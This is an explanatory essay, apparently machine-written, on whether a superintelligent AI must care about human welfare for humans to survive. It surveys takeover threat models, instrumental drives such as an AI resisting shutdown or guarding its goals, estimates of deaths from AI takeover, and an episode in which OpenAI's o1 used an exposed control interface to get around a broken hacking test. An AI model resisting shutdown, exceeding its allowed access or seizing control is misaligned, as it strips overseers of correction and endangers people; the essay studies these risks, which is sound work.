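# Whether powerful AI must care about human welfare to keep humans safe

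## What do "care" and "safe" mean in this question?

Since the 2000s, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about what would happen to people if they shared the world with a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Such a system could probably take from people whatever served its goals. One long-standing view is that humans would be safe only if the AI cared about them. Others hope that law, trade or the AI's obedience would protect people, or that a superintelligence would leave humans alone because it would give up very little by doing so. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the words "care" and "safe", each of which has several meanings.

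The usual comparison is with how humans treat animals. Suppose there are three people in the same valley. One keeps an old dog and pays for its arthritis pills, though the dog earns her nothing. Her neighbour, a dairy farmer, feeds his cows well and calls the vet promptly, but sends each cow to slaughter when her milk no longer covers the cost of her feed. The third is an engineer building a road through the valley, who has nothing against the hedgehogs and frogs there but has never thought about them. All three people have the power of life and death over animals and none of them is cruel, but the dog, the cows and the frogs are not equally safe.

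The farmer's motive and the engineer's have both reshaped the living world. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science estimate that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, thirty times as much as all wild land mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed roughly 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, about as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. The wild total has since more than halved, while the human and domesticated total has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. By total mass, cows would rank among the safest animals on Earth, so mass is a poor measure of safety. *Roadkill risk and population vulnerability in European birds and mammals* (Grilo, Koroleva et al., 2020) uses a model fitted to 90 published surveys to estimate that traffic may kill some 194 million birds and 29 million mammals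 in Europe every year.

### Five attitudes to humans

Here, caring about human welfare means valuing people's well-being for its own sake. Philosophers call this final value, as opposed to instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else. A rough test is whether the concern would continue if its object stopped being useful. A dog owner's concern for the dog would, but a farmer's worry about a sick dairy cow, though real, would end once the cow could no longer give milk. By this definition, an AI cares about human welfare if people's well-being counts for its own sake in what it chooses to do, whether or not the AI has feelings.

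Wanting humans to exist is easy to mistake for caring about their welfare. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the horses kept without an economic use were kept because some people like having them around. But a man can enjoy seeing horses in his field without caring whether they are lame. An AI might likewise value the existence of humans for its own sake, as a collector values stamps, and give no weight to how those humans live. Such an AI would have a reason to keep humans, though possibly in confinement.

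An AI can respect people's rights or boundaries without caring how they fare. It respects these if it rules out certain acts towards people (killing, confining, taking what is theirs, breaking a promise) whatever it would gain. A landowner can keep off a neighbour's field without caring whether the neighbour prospers. Someone who cares can also violate boundaries, as when a dog owner has her dog castrated for its own good. Talk of rights assumes that humans have moral status, meaning that they matter morally in their own right and that others can wrong them.

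Use means keeping humans because they serve some other goal, as a farmer keeps cows. Toleration means leaving humans alone, for whatever reason, despite being able to remove them. An engineer may tolerate the frogs on a slope where he has no plans to build, but only until a new route requires him to build there. He tolerates the frogs without caring about them, and people have this kind of toleration in mind when they suggest that a superintelligence might simply not bother with us.

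A hostile AI would count human life or happiness as bad in itself, and would give something up to reduce it. This attitude is common in films, but serious writers on the subject mostly set it aside. The physicist Stephen Hawking told Reddit users in 2015 that the danger was competence rather than malice (his answers are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He wrote that a person in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants.

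Hawking's dam builder is indifferent. Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to whether or how humans live. It is the zero point on a scale from hostility to care, so it excludes both, but it is compatible with the other three attitudes. An indifferent AI could use humans or tolerate them. It could even respect their boundaries, provided that it gives weight to its own conduct ("never break in") and not to the outcome for whoever is inside. Soares argues that an AI with no such scruple, and no other reason to spare people, would kill them, but others dispute how likely that is. Actual motives are often mixed, as with the many farmers who use their cows and are also fond of them.

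### Why intelligence does not settle the matter

The orthogonality thesis gives a reason not to assume that a machine will come to care about people simply by becoming intelligent enough. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) formulates it as the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a machine could plan brilliantly with the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. One objection is that if there are objective moral truths, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, then a superintelligence should understand them and behave well. Bostrom does not deny that such truths exist, but he replies that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He borrows an example from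 Derek Parfit of an imaginary man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who may well be irrational but could still be clever.

The thesis is only about what is possible, so a superintelligence could still care about people. Bostrom thinks deliberate effort might produce one that does, though a machine that values only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible, both in theory and as physical machines. The core of the idea is modest and not very controversial. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to name the step in the argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically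 nice".

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It has a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would improve its play. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) observes that nothing in a simple chess goal attaches a negative weight to murder. The robot also has a reason to protect its goal from editing, because it would play less chess if somebody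 made it value checkers as well. None of this reasoning depends on chess. Bostrom generalises it, arguing that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. These aims affect humans because humans might threaten the agent or its goals, and because their bodies and surroundings are made of matter the agent could use.

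How much this proves depends on how closely real systems resemble the chess robot. The argument assumes an agent that chooses its actions by how well they serve some future goal. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objected that the AI of its day did not work this way. That is a fair objection for chess programs, which have no information about being unplugged, but it has less force against a forecast about superintelligence. Bostrom also qualifies the argument. Hoarding resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot easily gather and convert them, and he admits that nobody yet fully understands the strategic reasons that apply to an agent facing rivals of similar power.

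The drives are also only defaults. Omohundro compares his unrestrained robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, and he calls for giving machines cooperative goals and constraining them with enforced laws. Cooperative goals might amount to something like care, but the laws, if they worked at all, could work on an AI that cared about nobody.

### Four levels of "safe"

At its weakest, "safe" means that humans stay alive, but this could refer to the species or to individual people. A species can be safe even when many of its members are killed. Grilo and colleagues estimate that European traffic kills a median of 2.7 house sparrows per kilometre of road each year, compared with 0.2 hazel grouse. Yet when they ranked 423 bird species by how much roads threaten their long-term persistence, the hazel grouse was the most vulnerable and the house sparrow was 420th. People who ask whether AI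 will leave humans alive usually mean both that humanity continues and that those now living do not die in the process. An AI that preserved a few thousand people in a reserve and let the rest die would have saved the species, but hardly anyone would call that safe.

A higher standard is that people are alive and nobody starves or torments them. Cows on a well-run dairy farm can be safe in this sense for years.

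The herd's good treatment is not secure, because it depends on the price of milk. Bostrom describes the same weakness in an AI whose final goal is to calculate pi. The AI cooperates with humans as long as that yields the most decimals. Once it expects more decimals from a world without humans, it stops cooperating at once, although its goal has not changed. Observers cannot judge this kind of safety from the AI's behaviour, however long it has behaved well, because the safety depends on what the AI would do if circumstances changed. Care helps because it does not lapse when people stop being profitable, but it is no guarantee, since it can fade for other reasons, as when owners sometimes tire of their dogs.

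The most demanding standard is that people live well and have a secure say in their own lives. The old dog does not reach it, however devoted her owner is, because she has no say in where she lives or whether she has puppies. Perhaps a dog loses little by that, but most people in her position would think they had lost a great deal. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes that he cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilization, not only about whether people literally die. One can call a future "survivable" if humans stay alive in it, whatever their lives are like, and "good" only if it meets the most demanding standard.

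### Three claims inside one question

Separating these meanings divides the question into three claims. The survival claim is that humans will stay alive beside a superintelligence only if it cares about them. The good-future claim is that people will live well and have a secure say in their future only if it cares. The sufficiency claim is that the AI's care is enough, either for survival or for a good future.

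Anyone who accepts the survival claim must also accept the good-future claim, because people have to be alive to live well. But someone can accept only the good-future claim. For example, a lawyer might agree with Omohundro that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm, and reject the survival claim because she expects something similar to restrain an uncaring AI. She could still accept the good-future claim if she believes that no law could make such an AI build a world worth living in, since it is far easier to forbid killing than to require an interest in how someone's life turns out.

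One can also think care is necessary for survival but not sufficient. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leans this way. Its page *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that you could easily keep forty-one stones in your house but almost certainly don't. Being easy isn't enough reason for an AI to preserve humans, so it would have to care at least a little. The same page warns that an AI with preferences involving humans would probably not turn out well for them either. But that warning covers any preference involving humans, which may fall well short of care. A clearer example of care not being enough is a dog owner who lovingly feeds her dog chocolate, which can kill dogs.

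Someone else might accept the sufficiency claim but deny that care is necessary for safety or good lives. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called for AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her child. An engineer could agree that such an AI would keep people safe and give them good lives, but expect a reliably obedient AI with no concern for anyone to do both equally well. Another person might trust the motherly AI to keep people alive but doubt that it would give them a good future, since it could keep everyone fed, healthy and protected permanently without letting them decide anything.

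## Would a wholly indifferent AI let humans live?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that gave no weight to humans would kill them without ill will. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

This is a claim about what follows from indifference, and it leaves open whether a real AI would be indifferent. When readers of *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that an AI might care about people a little, Soares answered, for the third time and with some exasperation, that the post took indifference as given. The argument has four premises:

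1. The AI can take whatever it wants from humans, and they cannot stop it.
2. At least one of its goals can always use more energy, matter or time.
3. Sparing humans uses up some energy, matter or time.
4. Nothing else in the AI's goals makes up for that cost.

If all four premises are true, an AI that always does whatever best serves its goals will not spare humans. The premises don't specify how much sparing humans would set back those goals. Most people first object that the setback would be tiny, and they are right about its size.

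### How much would sparing humans cost?

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled a distance d, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of that light with an area of πR². Dividing the disc by the sphere gives Earth's share:

πR² / (4πd²) = R² / (4d²)

R is about 6.37 million metres and d is about 150 billion metres, so the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. As a percentage, that is 0.000000045%. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the right ratio in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, but their percentage is a hundred times too large.)

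Keeping people alive without preserving Earth would take far less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the 174,000 or so terawatts of sunlight Earth receives, and two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The 800 gigawatts is a bare minimum, because it includes the energy in people's food but not the energy needed to grow the food or keep anyone warm.

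To spare Earth, an AI might have to do more than give up the sunlight that reaches the planet. An AI that wanted the rest of the Sun's energy might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a note to the supplement that leaving a hole for Earth would take work. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth have to orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap between them would not naturally stay lined up with the planet. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

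Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels only if it lay outside Earth's orbit. His example, a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. The same panels at Earth's distance would catch about 4.5 times as much sunlight, though they would run hotter. An AI that built farther out for our sake could therefore give up much more than one part in 2.2 billion.

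### Why industry might kill people before a blocked Sun did

Peters's partial sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Long before an AI could build one, it would need mines, factories and power stations, and the first of these would probably be on Earth. In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano says that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere.

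One by-product is heat. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, even if the power station emits no carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what this does to a planet where energy use keeps growing. A planet settles at the temperature where it radiates as much energy as it takes in, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If Q is the waste heat per square metre and F is the sunlight that the planet absorbs per square metre, their equation simplifies to:

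T / T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^(1/4)

Here T is the surface temperature, measured from absolute zero, and T₀ is what it would be without the waste heat. Q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre and F is about 240, so the present effect is negligible. Ten doublings of energy use would raise Q to 41 and warm the surface by about 12°C. Waste heat would match absorbed sunlight between the twelfth and thirteenth doublings, raising Earth's average temperature from about 15°C to nearly 70°C.

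At 1% growth a year, reaching that point takes nearly nine centuries, which fits Balbi and Lingam's conclusion that an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. An industry that doubled every year would reach it in about thirteen years. The model is crude because it treats the planet as a single point and holds its reflectivity and greenhouse effect fixed. It also assumes that the energy comes from fuels such as uranium or coal. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat because they mostly collect light that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land.

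An AI would need some reason to stop generating heat before the planet became too hot for people. Its own needs might not give it that reason, since machines can work at temperatures that would kill people and their crops. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the supplement that an AI might boil off the oceans by using them to cool its computers.

### What the billionaire's $77 proves

Some "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that the billionaire Bernard Arnault won't send you $77, though he could easily afford to. The $77 is the same fraction of his $170 billion as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's total output.

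Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One pointed out that he has given eight-figure sums to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky says he meant only that Arnault, however rich, will not spend $77 on a particular goal that isn't his. If Arnault bought a $77 cookie, it would be mainly because he wanted one, not because he has $170 billion. Giving at random wouldn't help you much either, because he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

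A better objection is that humans would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, not to be given something new. Plenty of people who would refuse to give a stranger $77 would never steal $77 from him. But this difference matters only to an AI that respects boundaries, and for such an AI the premise that nothing makes up for the sunlight it gives up would be false, so the analogy doesn't apply.

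The Arnault analogy shows that being able to afford something is not a reason to buy it, and the example of the forty-one stones in the supplement makes the same point. Neither example is evidence that an AI would have no interest in keeping people alive. We know that Arnault has no particular wish to send you $77 because we know something about billionaires, but we have no comparable knowledge of superintelligences because no one has encountered one.

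### Would the AI leave for space?

Space has far more energy and metal than Earth, and a machine needs neither air nor soil, so an AI might mine the asteroids. Soares replies that it could mine Earth as well, and that it would have a reason to use anything on Earth that yielded more resources than collecting it used up.

Christiano includes living things among the fuel. He estimates, using a figure he admits he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight brings to the same area. An AI with good solar panels could collect that much energy by waiting a couple of weeks. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error, and he seems to be right. An AI that destroyed the living world would probably not do so mainly for fuel.

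The better reply to the asteroid objection is that the AI would start on Earth. Even if it wanted only a few solar systems, the most straightforward way to get them would be to use Earth's materials first. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity would probably die "just by being at ground zero". Keeping Earth livable would delay the AI, and because the universe is expanding, an AI that left later could reach fewer galaxies. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and he considers the loss minuscule. An AI with even a slight reason to spare people might easily accept that loss, but an AI with no such reason would still prefer to leave a month earlier.

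Leaving humans behind might also be risky for the AI. Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than setting up surveillance that clever humans couldn't evade. One commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with that person's body. If so, an AI that wanted people alive could easily spare the energy to guard them. An indifferent AI would only compare the resources needed to guard people with those needed to kill them, and the guards would keep using resources.

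### Would its goals need that much?

An AI might have modest goals, just as most people want a house rather than a galaxy, or it might stop once it had achieved its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one insatiable want is enough to keep an AI seeking resources. Divers fight for air when their equipment fails, but they don't stockpile oxygen once they can breathe. They would probably still accept more money if it were easy to get, so their wants as a whole have no limit. Likewise, an AI might satisfy nearly all its goals with the output of a single nuclear power plant and use everything else in the universe for the one that remained.

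Even a simple goal could use a lot of resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is for a particular car to be red. After painting the car, it can still spend energy on becoming more certain that the car is red and on defences against anyone who might paint it blue. This assumes that the AI considers ever smaller doubts worth acting on. An AI that was satisfied with 99% certainty would stop much earlier.

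Making an AI lazy, so that it stops when the result is good enough, doesn't guarantee safety. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the easiest way for a lazy AI to get a job done might be to build a harder-working AI and hand the job over. Yudkowsky makes the point more technically in his essay on sunlight. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any good enough plan, and one such plan can be to build a maximiser, an agent that always pursues the best result. But this doesn't show that a lazy AI would probably build a maximiser, since it might equally well do the job itself and stop.

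Another reason to doubt that AIs will be easygoing is that companies make more money from AIs that solve hard problems. Yudkowsky's example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a hacking test, the program o1 was supposed to attack failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network and found a control interface the testers had left exposed by mistake. It then started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. So training on hard problems can produce persistence. But o1 was persistent about a task somebody had set, and the episode is no evidence that it wanted more computers once the task was over.

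Yudkowsky also warns against taking comfort from clever people who show no wish to rule the universe. Nobody has ever offered them the chance, and they might take it if someone did.

An AI might dislike growth or change for its own sake, a possibility Ryan Greenblatt considers in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. By "takeover" he means that AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Such a dislike is a problem for the claim that one insatiable want is enough to make an indifferent AI a threat to humans. It would count against every new mine and power station, and if it were strong enough, it could outweigh the wants that favoured building them. People might then survive even though the AI gave them no thought.

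Greenblatt doubts that this would change the outcome much. If several AIs held power and only some wanted rapid growth, those AIs would pursue it unless the others fought them or reached an agreement with them. Even an AI that didn't want rapid growth might kill people as a side effect of whatever else it did. His answer is reasonable, but the premise about resources is still a likely guess, because a superintelligence might have goals it could pursue without the land people live on.

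### Could humans and AIs simply avoid each other?

Animals whose interests clash often leave each other alone. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys without eating the young ones, which would be easy prey. Swimmers avoid jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them. Rival gangs may kill some of each other's members, but they often divide up a city because the extra territory isn't worth a fight to the finish. A superintelligence and humanity might reach a similar arrangement. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to kill people, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them, so it isn't obvious that a more capable AI would be more dangerous.

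But the gangs hold back because each can hurt the other, and humans could not hurt an all-powerful AI. The wolves seem to gain from sparing the monkeys, because they catch rodents more easily among them. Whether humans could be similarly useful to an AI is a question about trade, discussed later. Jellyfish are fairly safe from swimmers because hardly anyone wants to build on the open sea.

Avoidance works less well when the stronger side wants the place where the weaker side lives. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people try to protect them and hardly anyone hates them. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is because people also want other things, such as land and wood. Greater ability makes avoidance easier, but it also makes more places worth using. The frogs on the engineer's slope were safe from his great-grandfather because he could not have built a road there.

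Some people doubt that any single AI would ever be all-powerful. If an AI tried to kill everyone but lacked the means, humans would survive because of their own strength, whatever the AI's attitude to them. But Christiano thinks that weak AIs could still kill a lot of people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats, or because they had no other way to be sure that humans were not a danger.

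Several powerful AIs might also keep one another in check, but this would help humans only if one of the AIs had a reason to protect them. A commenter on Soares's post observed that European colonial powers fought each other constantly, and their fighting did not save the people whose land they were taking.

Christiano thinks that rivalry among AIs would make humans less likely to survive. As a group, the AIs would gain almost nothing in the long run by finishing their expansion a few days earlier. But an AI that gets a few days ahead of its competitors may win a much larger share of the total, so any AI that slowed down to be careful with Earth could lose out to the others. He considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. It could kill people even if every AI involved would slightly prefer them to live.

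### Where the two sides agree

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to be certain that people would die, but in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at only about 25% if AIs take over. Christiano thinks AIs are less likely to wipe out humanity through complete indifference than through war with each other, through the takeover itself, or because they want something that is bad for people.

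Much of this disagreement is about whether an AI would have even a very slight reason to keep humans alive. Greenblatt thinks it probably would. But he expects that every human would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, if AIs had effectively all power and no motive of their own or outside incentive to spare people. Christiano also accepts that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people.

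## How little care would be enough to keep humans alive?

In a 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. An AI wholly indifferent to humans would still kill them for that gain. But Christiano argued that because the gain is so small, even a tiny preference about whether humans live would determine what the AI did.

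He illustrated the size of these fractions with human spending. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would willingly spend far more to protect the environment, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

A tiny preference can also endanger people. An AI might mildly dislike humans, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Sparing people would still take few resources, but that would not protect them, because the AI would not be killing them to save resources.

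### The price of a month

Most of the cost of sparing people is the month or so of delay that Christiano expects, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, provides the figures needed to price it. Because the universe is expanding faster and faster, a traveller leaving Earth today could never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away, even at the speed of light. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius r, the share lost in a year is roughly:

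3 × (1 light year) / r = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about 3 of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. A month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion out of reach, which is within Christiano's range, and a day's delay one part in 1.8 trillion. Christiano points out that people who expect AI to advance explosively fast, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, should expect a delay of hours or days. So the people most convinced that everyone would die should also think that AI would lose the least by sparing humans.

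The calculation assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The proportion lost is about the same whether the AI's spacecraft travel at 2% of the speed of light or at 100%. The loss would be larger if aliens were spreading towards us and claiming galaxies first. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, allows for this and still puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million, or about a billionth for a month's delay.

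### Slight compared with what?

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to using everything it can reach and a value of w to human survival. If sparing people requires giving up a fraction c of that, the AI will spare them when w is greater than c. If c is one part in 60 billion, w can be extremely small and still exceed c.

But w is small only in comparison with the reachable universe. One part in 60 billion of that universe is about a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars. To give up those stars, the AI has to prefer keeping humans alive to anything else it could do with that many stars.

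One reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose this AI as many points as it would gain from 8 million stars. The reader thought the AI would slow its expansion to spare people. But by Ord's figures, thousands of stars become unreachable every second, so the AI would not be willing to delay its expansion by even half an hour.

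In the forum discussion of the Redwood Research notes, another commenter called it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about something will give it a slight share of resources. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, you buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of your fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that cares slightly about Earth will give it nothing if every galaxy has a better use, unless the AI likes variety or gains less and less from each extra galaxy.

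Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would set aside a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however large they become. He thinks this is a natural way to care. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His opponent answered that this is a human quirk and an AI trained by reward would be unlikely to share it.

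The example does show that capable minds can care in this way. But people who refuse to kill for a galaxy may be obeying a rule against killing, out of respect for boundaries, as much as valuing the lives they spare. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive merely because they were using some of it first. Christiano's argument that sparing people would take few resources is therefore weaker than it first appears. It works for an AI that measures its losses as a share of all available resources, but an AI that measures them by the number of stars it gives up would need to care about people a great deal.

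### Would an AI care even that much?

Christiano's main evidence that a powerful AI might care slightly about humans is that humans care about weaker creatures. People are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would devote well over a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. They kill cows for meat, but they wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. He also expects most minds to have a messy mix of preferences, and a larger mix is more likely to include a small amount of kindness.

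Yudkowsky thinks that human kindness came from a string of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, for example, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI would have a different history, so he expects it to have essentially no kindness. Christiano replies that if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and an AI's history might include some of its own. Developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for seeming kind. He accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its training kept punishing kindness. He could see the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

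Yudkowsky and Christiano both reason from a single example, humans. Yudkowsky's list of accidents explains why humans are kind, but it doesn't show that other ways of becoming kind are rare. Christiano's reply makes an estimate of zero unreasonable, but gives little support to any particular higher number.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt has nevertheless tried to put numbers on the whole question. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so his percentages are guesses. They all assume that AIs have already taken over. He defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into someone very different, or copies their minds into a computer in a way they would reject on reflection.

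He starts with industrial expansion. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at 85%, counting both their own care and payment from somebody else. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

So there is about a 68% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to protect people. He also sees a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for people. A large motive would probably succeed where a small one failed, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the 68% to 72%. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which lowers the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity to about 25%. Some people survive in some of those cases, so he puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 15%.

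He adds that the AIs might actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and that people might die in the takeover itself.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs want people dead, or want something equally bad for them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but on average 25% of people die | 5% |

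The figures for the takeover apply only if industry hasn't already killed everyone. Adding up the last column gives 24%, and treating the three causes as separate risks gives 22.5%. Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of humanity that dies is:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

This 50% is an average over very different outcomes, and it doesn't mean that he expects half of humanity to die.

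The result depends heavily on the 85%. The reader who imagined the AI with points for stars put the chance that AIs would have even a slight motive at no more than 10–15%. He gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to deals with humans in other versions of history, and 5–10% to deals with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from 68% to 12%. Another commenter thought AIs were at most about 25% likely to spare people out of niceness, and said his own estimate was much lower.

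Greenblatt became a bit less optimistic during the forum discussion. He put the chance that AIs would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on people at about 35%. He put the chance that payment from others, beings nobody has met, would persuade them at 75%, provided that the AIs took such payments seriously and nobody offered more for something else. If the two chances were independent, they would combine to 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But he agrees that they are linked, because if AIs rarely care about humans, probably few others would pay for them either. Without any payment, his first step gives only 0.35 × 0.80, or 28%, so much of his optimism about survival depends on these payments.

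John Clark Levin, who also replied to Greenblatt, expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. He doubts that an AI would stop halfway. He thinks people facing boiling oceans would fight, so either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed, nothing would be left to limit the deaths. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill, say, 35% or 50% of the passengers.

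The comparison is loose, as Levin himself says. Passengers in a crash all suffer roughly the same impact, but an AI could choose whom to kill and when to stop. His point about resistance is stronger, because it means an AI with a slight wish to spare people might first give them a reason to fight it.

### When a little care would not be enough

An AI might care a little about people but also be impatient. Suppose it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay would then reduce the value it could get by about one part in 1,200, some 50 million times more than the loss of galaxies would. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover, since much of the reward would come late, and would be more willing to make a deal with humans. Impatience therefore makes a takeover less likely, but it wouldn't help people much if one happened.

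Competition among AIs has a similar effect, since an AI that fell behind could lose much of its share of resources to the others. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive would not accept that risk, though AIs that trusted one another enough could agree to slow down together.

An AI that cares slightly about keeping humans alive might also never act on it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very weak desires that have nothing to do with their other work, even when doing so would take little effort. For example, someone can sincerely want to return a neighbour's dish and still not do it for years. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industry might be better at acting on such desires, but he doesn't rule out that it would neglect this one.

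Humans would probably be in the most danger during a takeover. If killing people raised an AI's chance of winning by one in a million, that would be worth 60,000 times as much to it as the month it would lose by sparing them. Several commenters therefore thought a rogue AI would kill most people early, perhaps by starting a nuclear war or releasing an engineered virus. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population, often because bloodshed would make the coup less likely to succeed. An AI that gained control gradually might likewise find that mass killing only provoked resistance. His critics answered that an AI, unlike coup leaders, wouldn't need people to rule over.

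How much care is needed probably depends on how much stronger the AI is than humanity. An AI that could easily defeat humanity would gain almost nothing by killing people, so a little care might be enough to stop it. An AI that was only slightly stronger could gain a lot by killing people, so it would need to care about them a great deal.

### Care for the wrong thing

Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI builds an optimised facsimile of them. He compared this to people who decide to preserve nature but might also want to end the suffering of wild animals and adjust the landscape to their taste. The result might not be the same nature.

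In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that values people as relics of its own history. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* suggests that it might keep human brains "in amber", or a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. Either would preserve the history the AI valued, but the people would be dead. An AI that found minds fascinating would be no safer, because it could probably use the same matter to build minds that interested it more.

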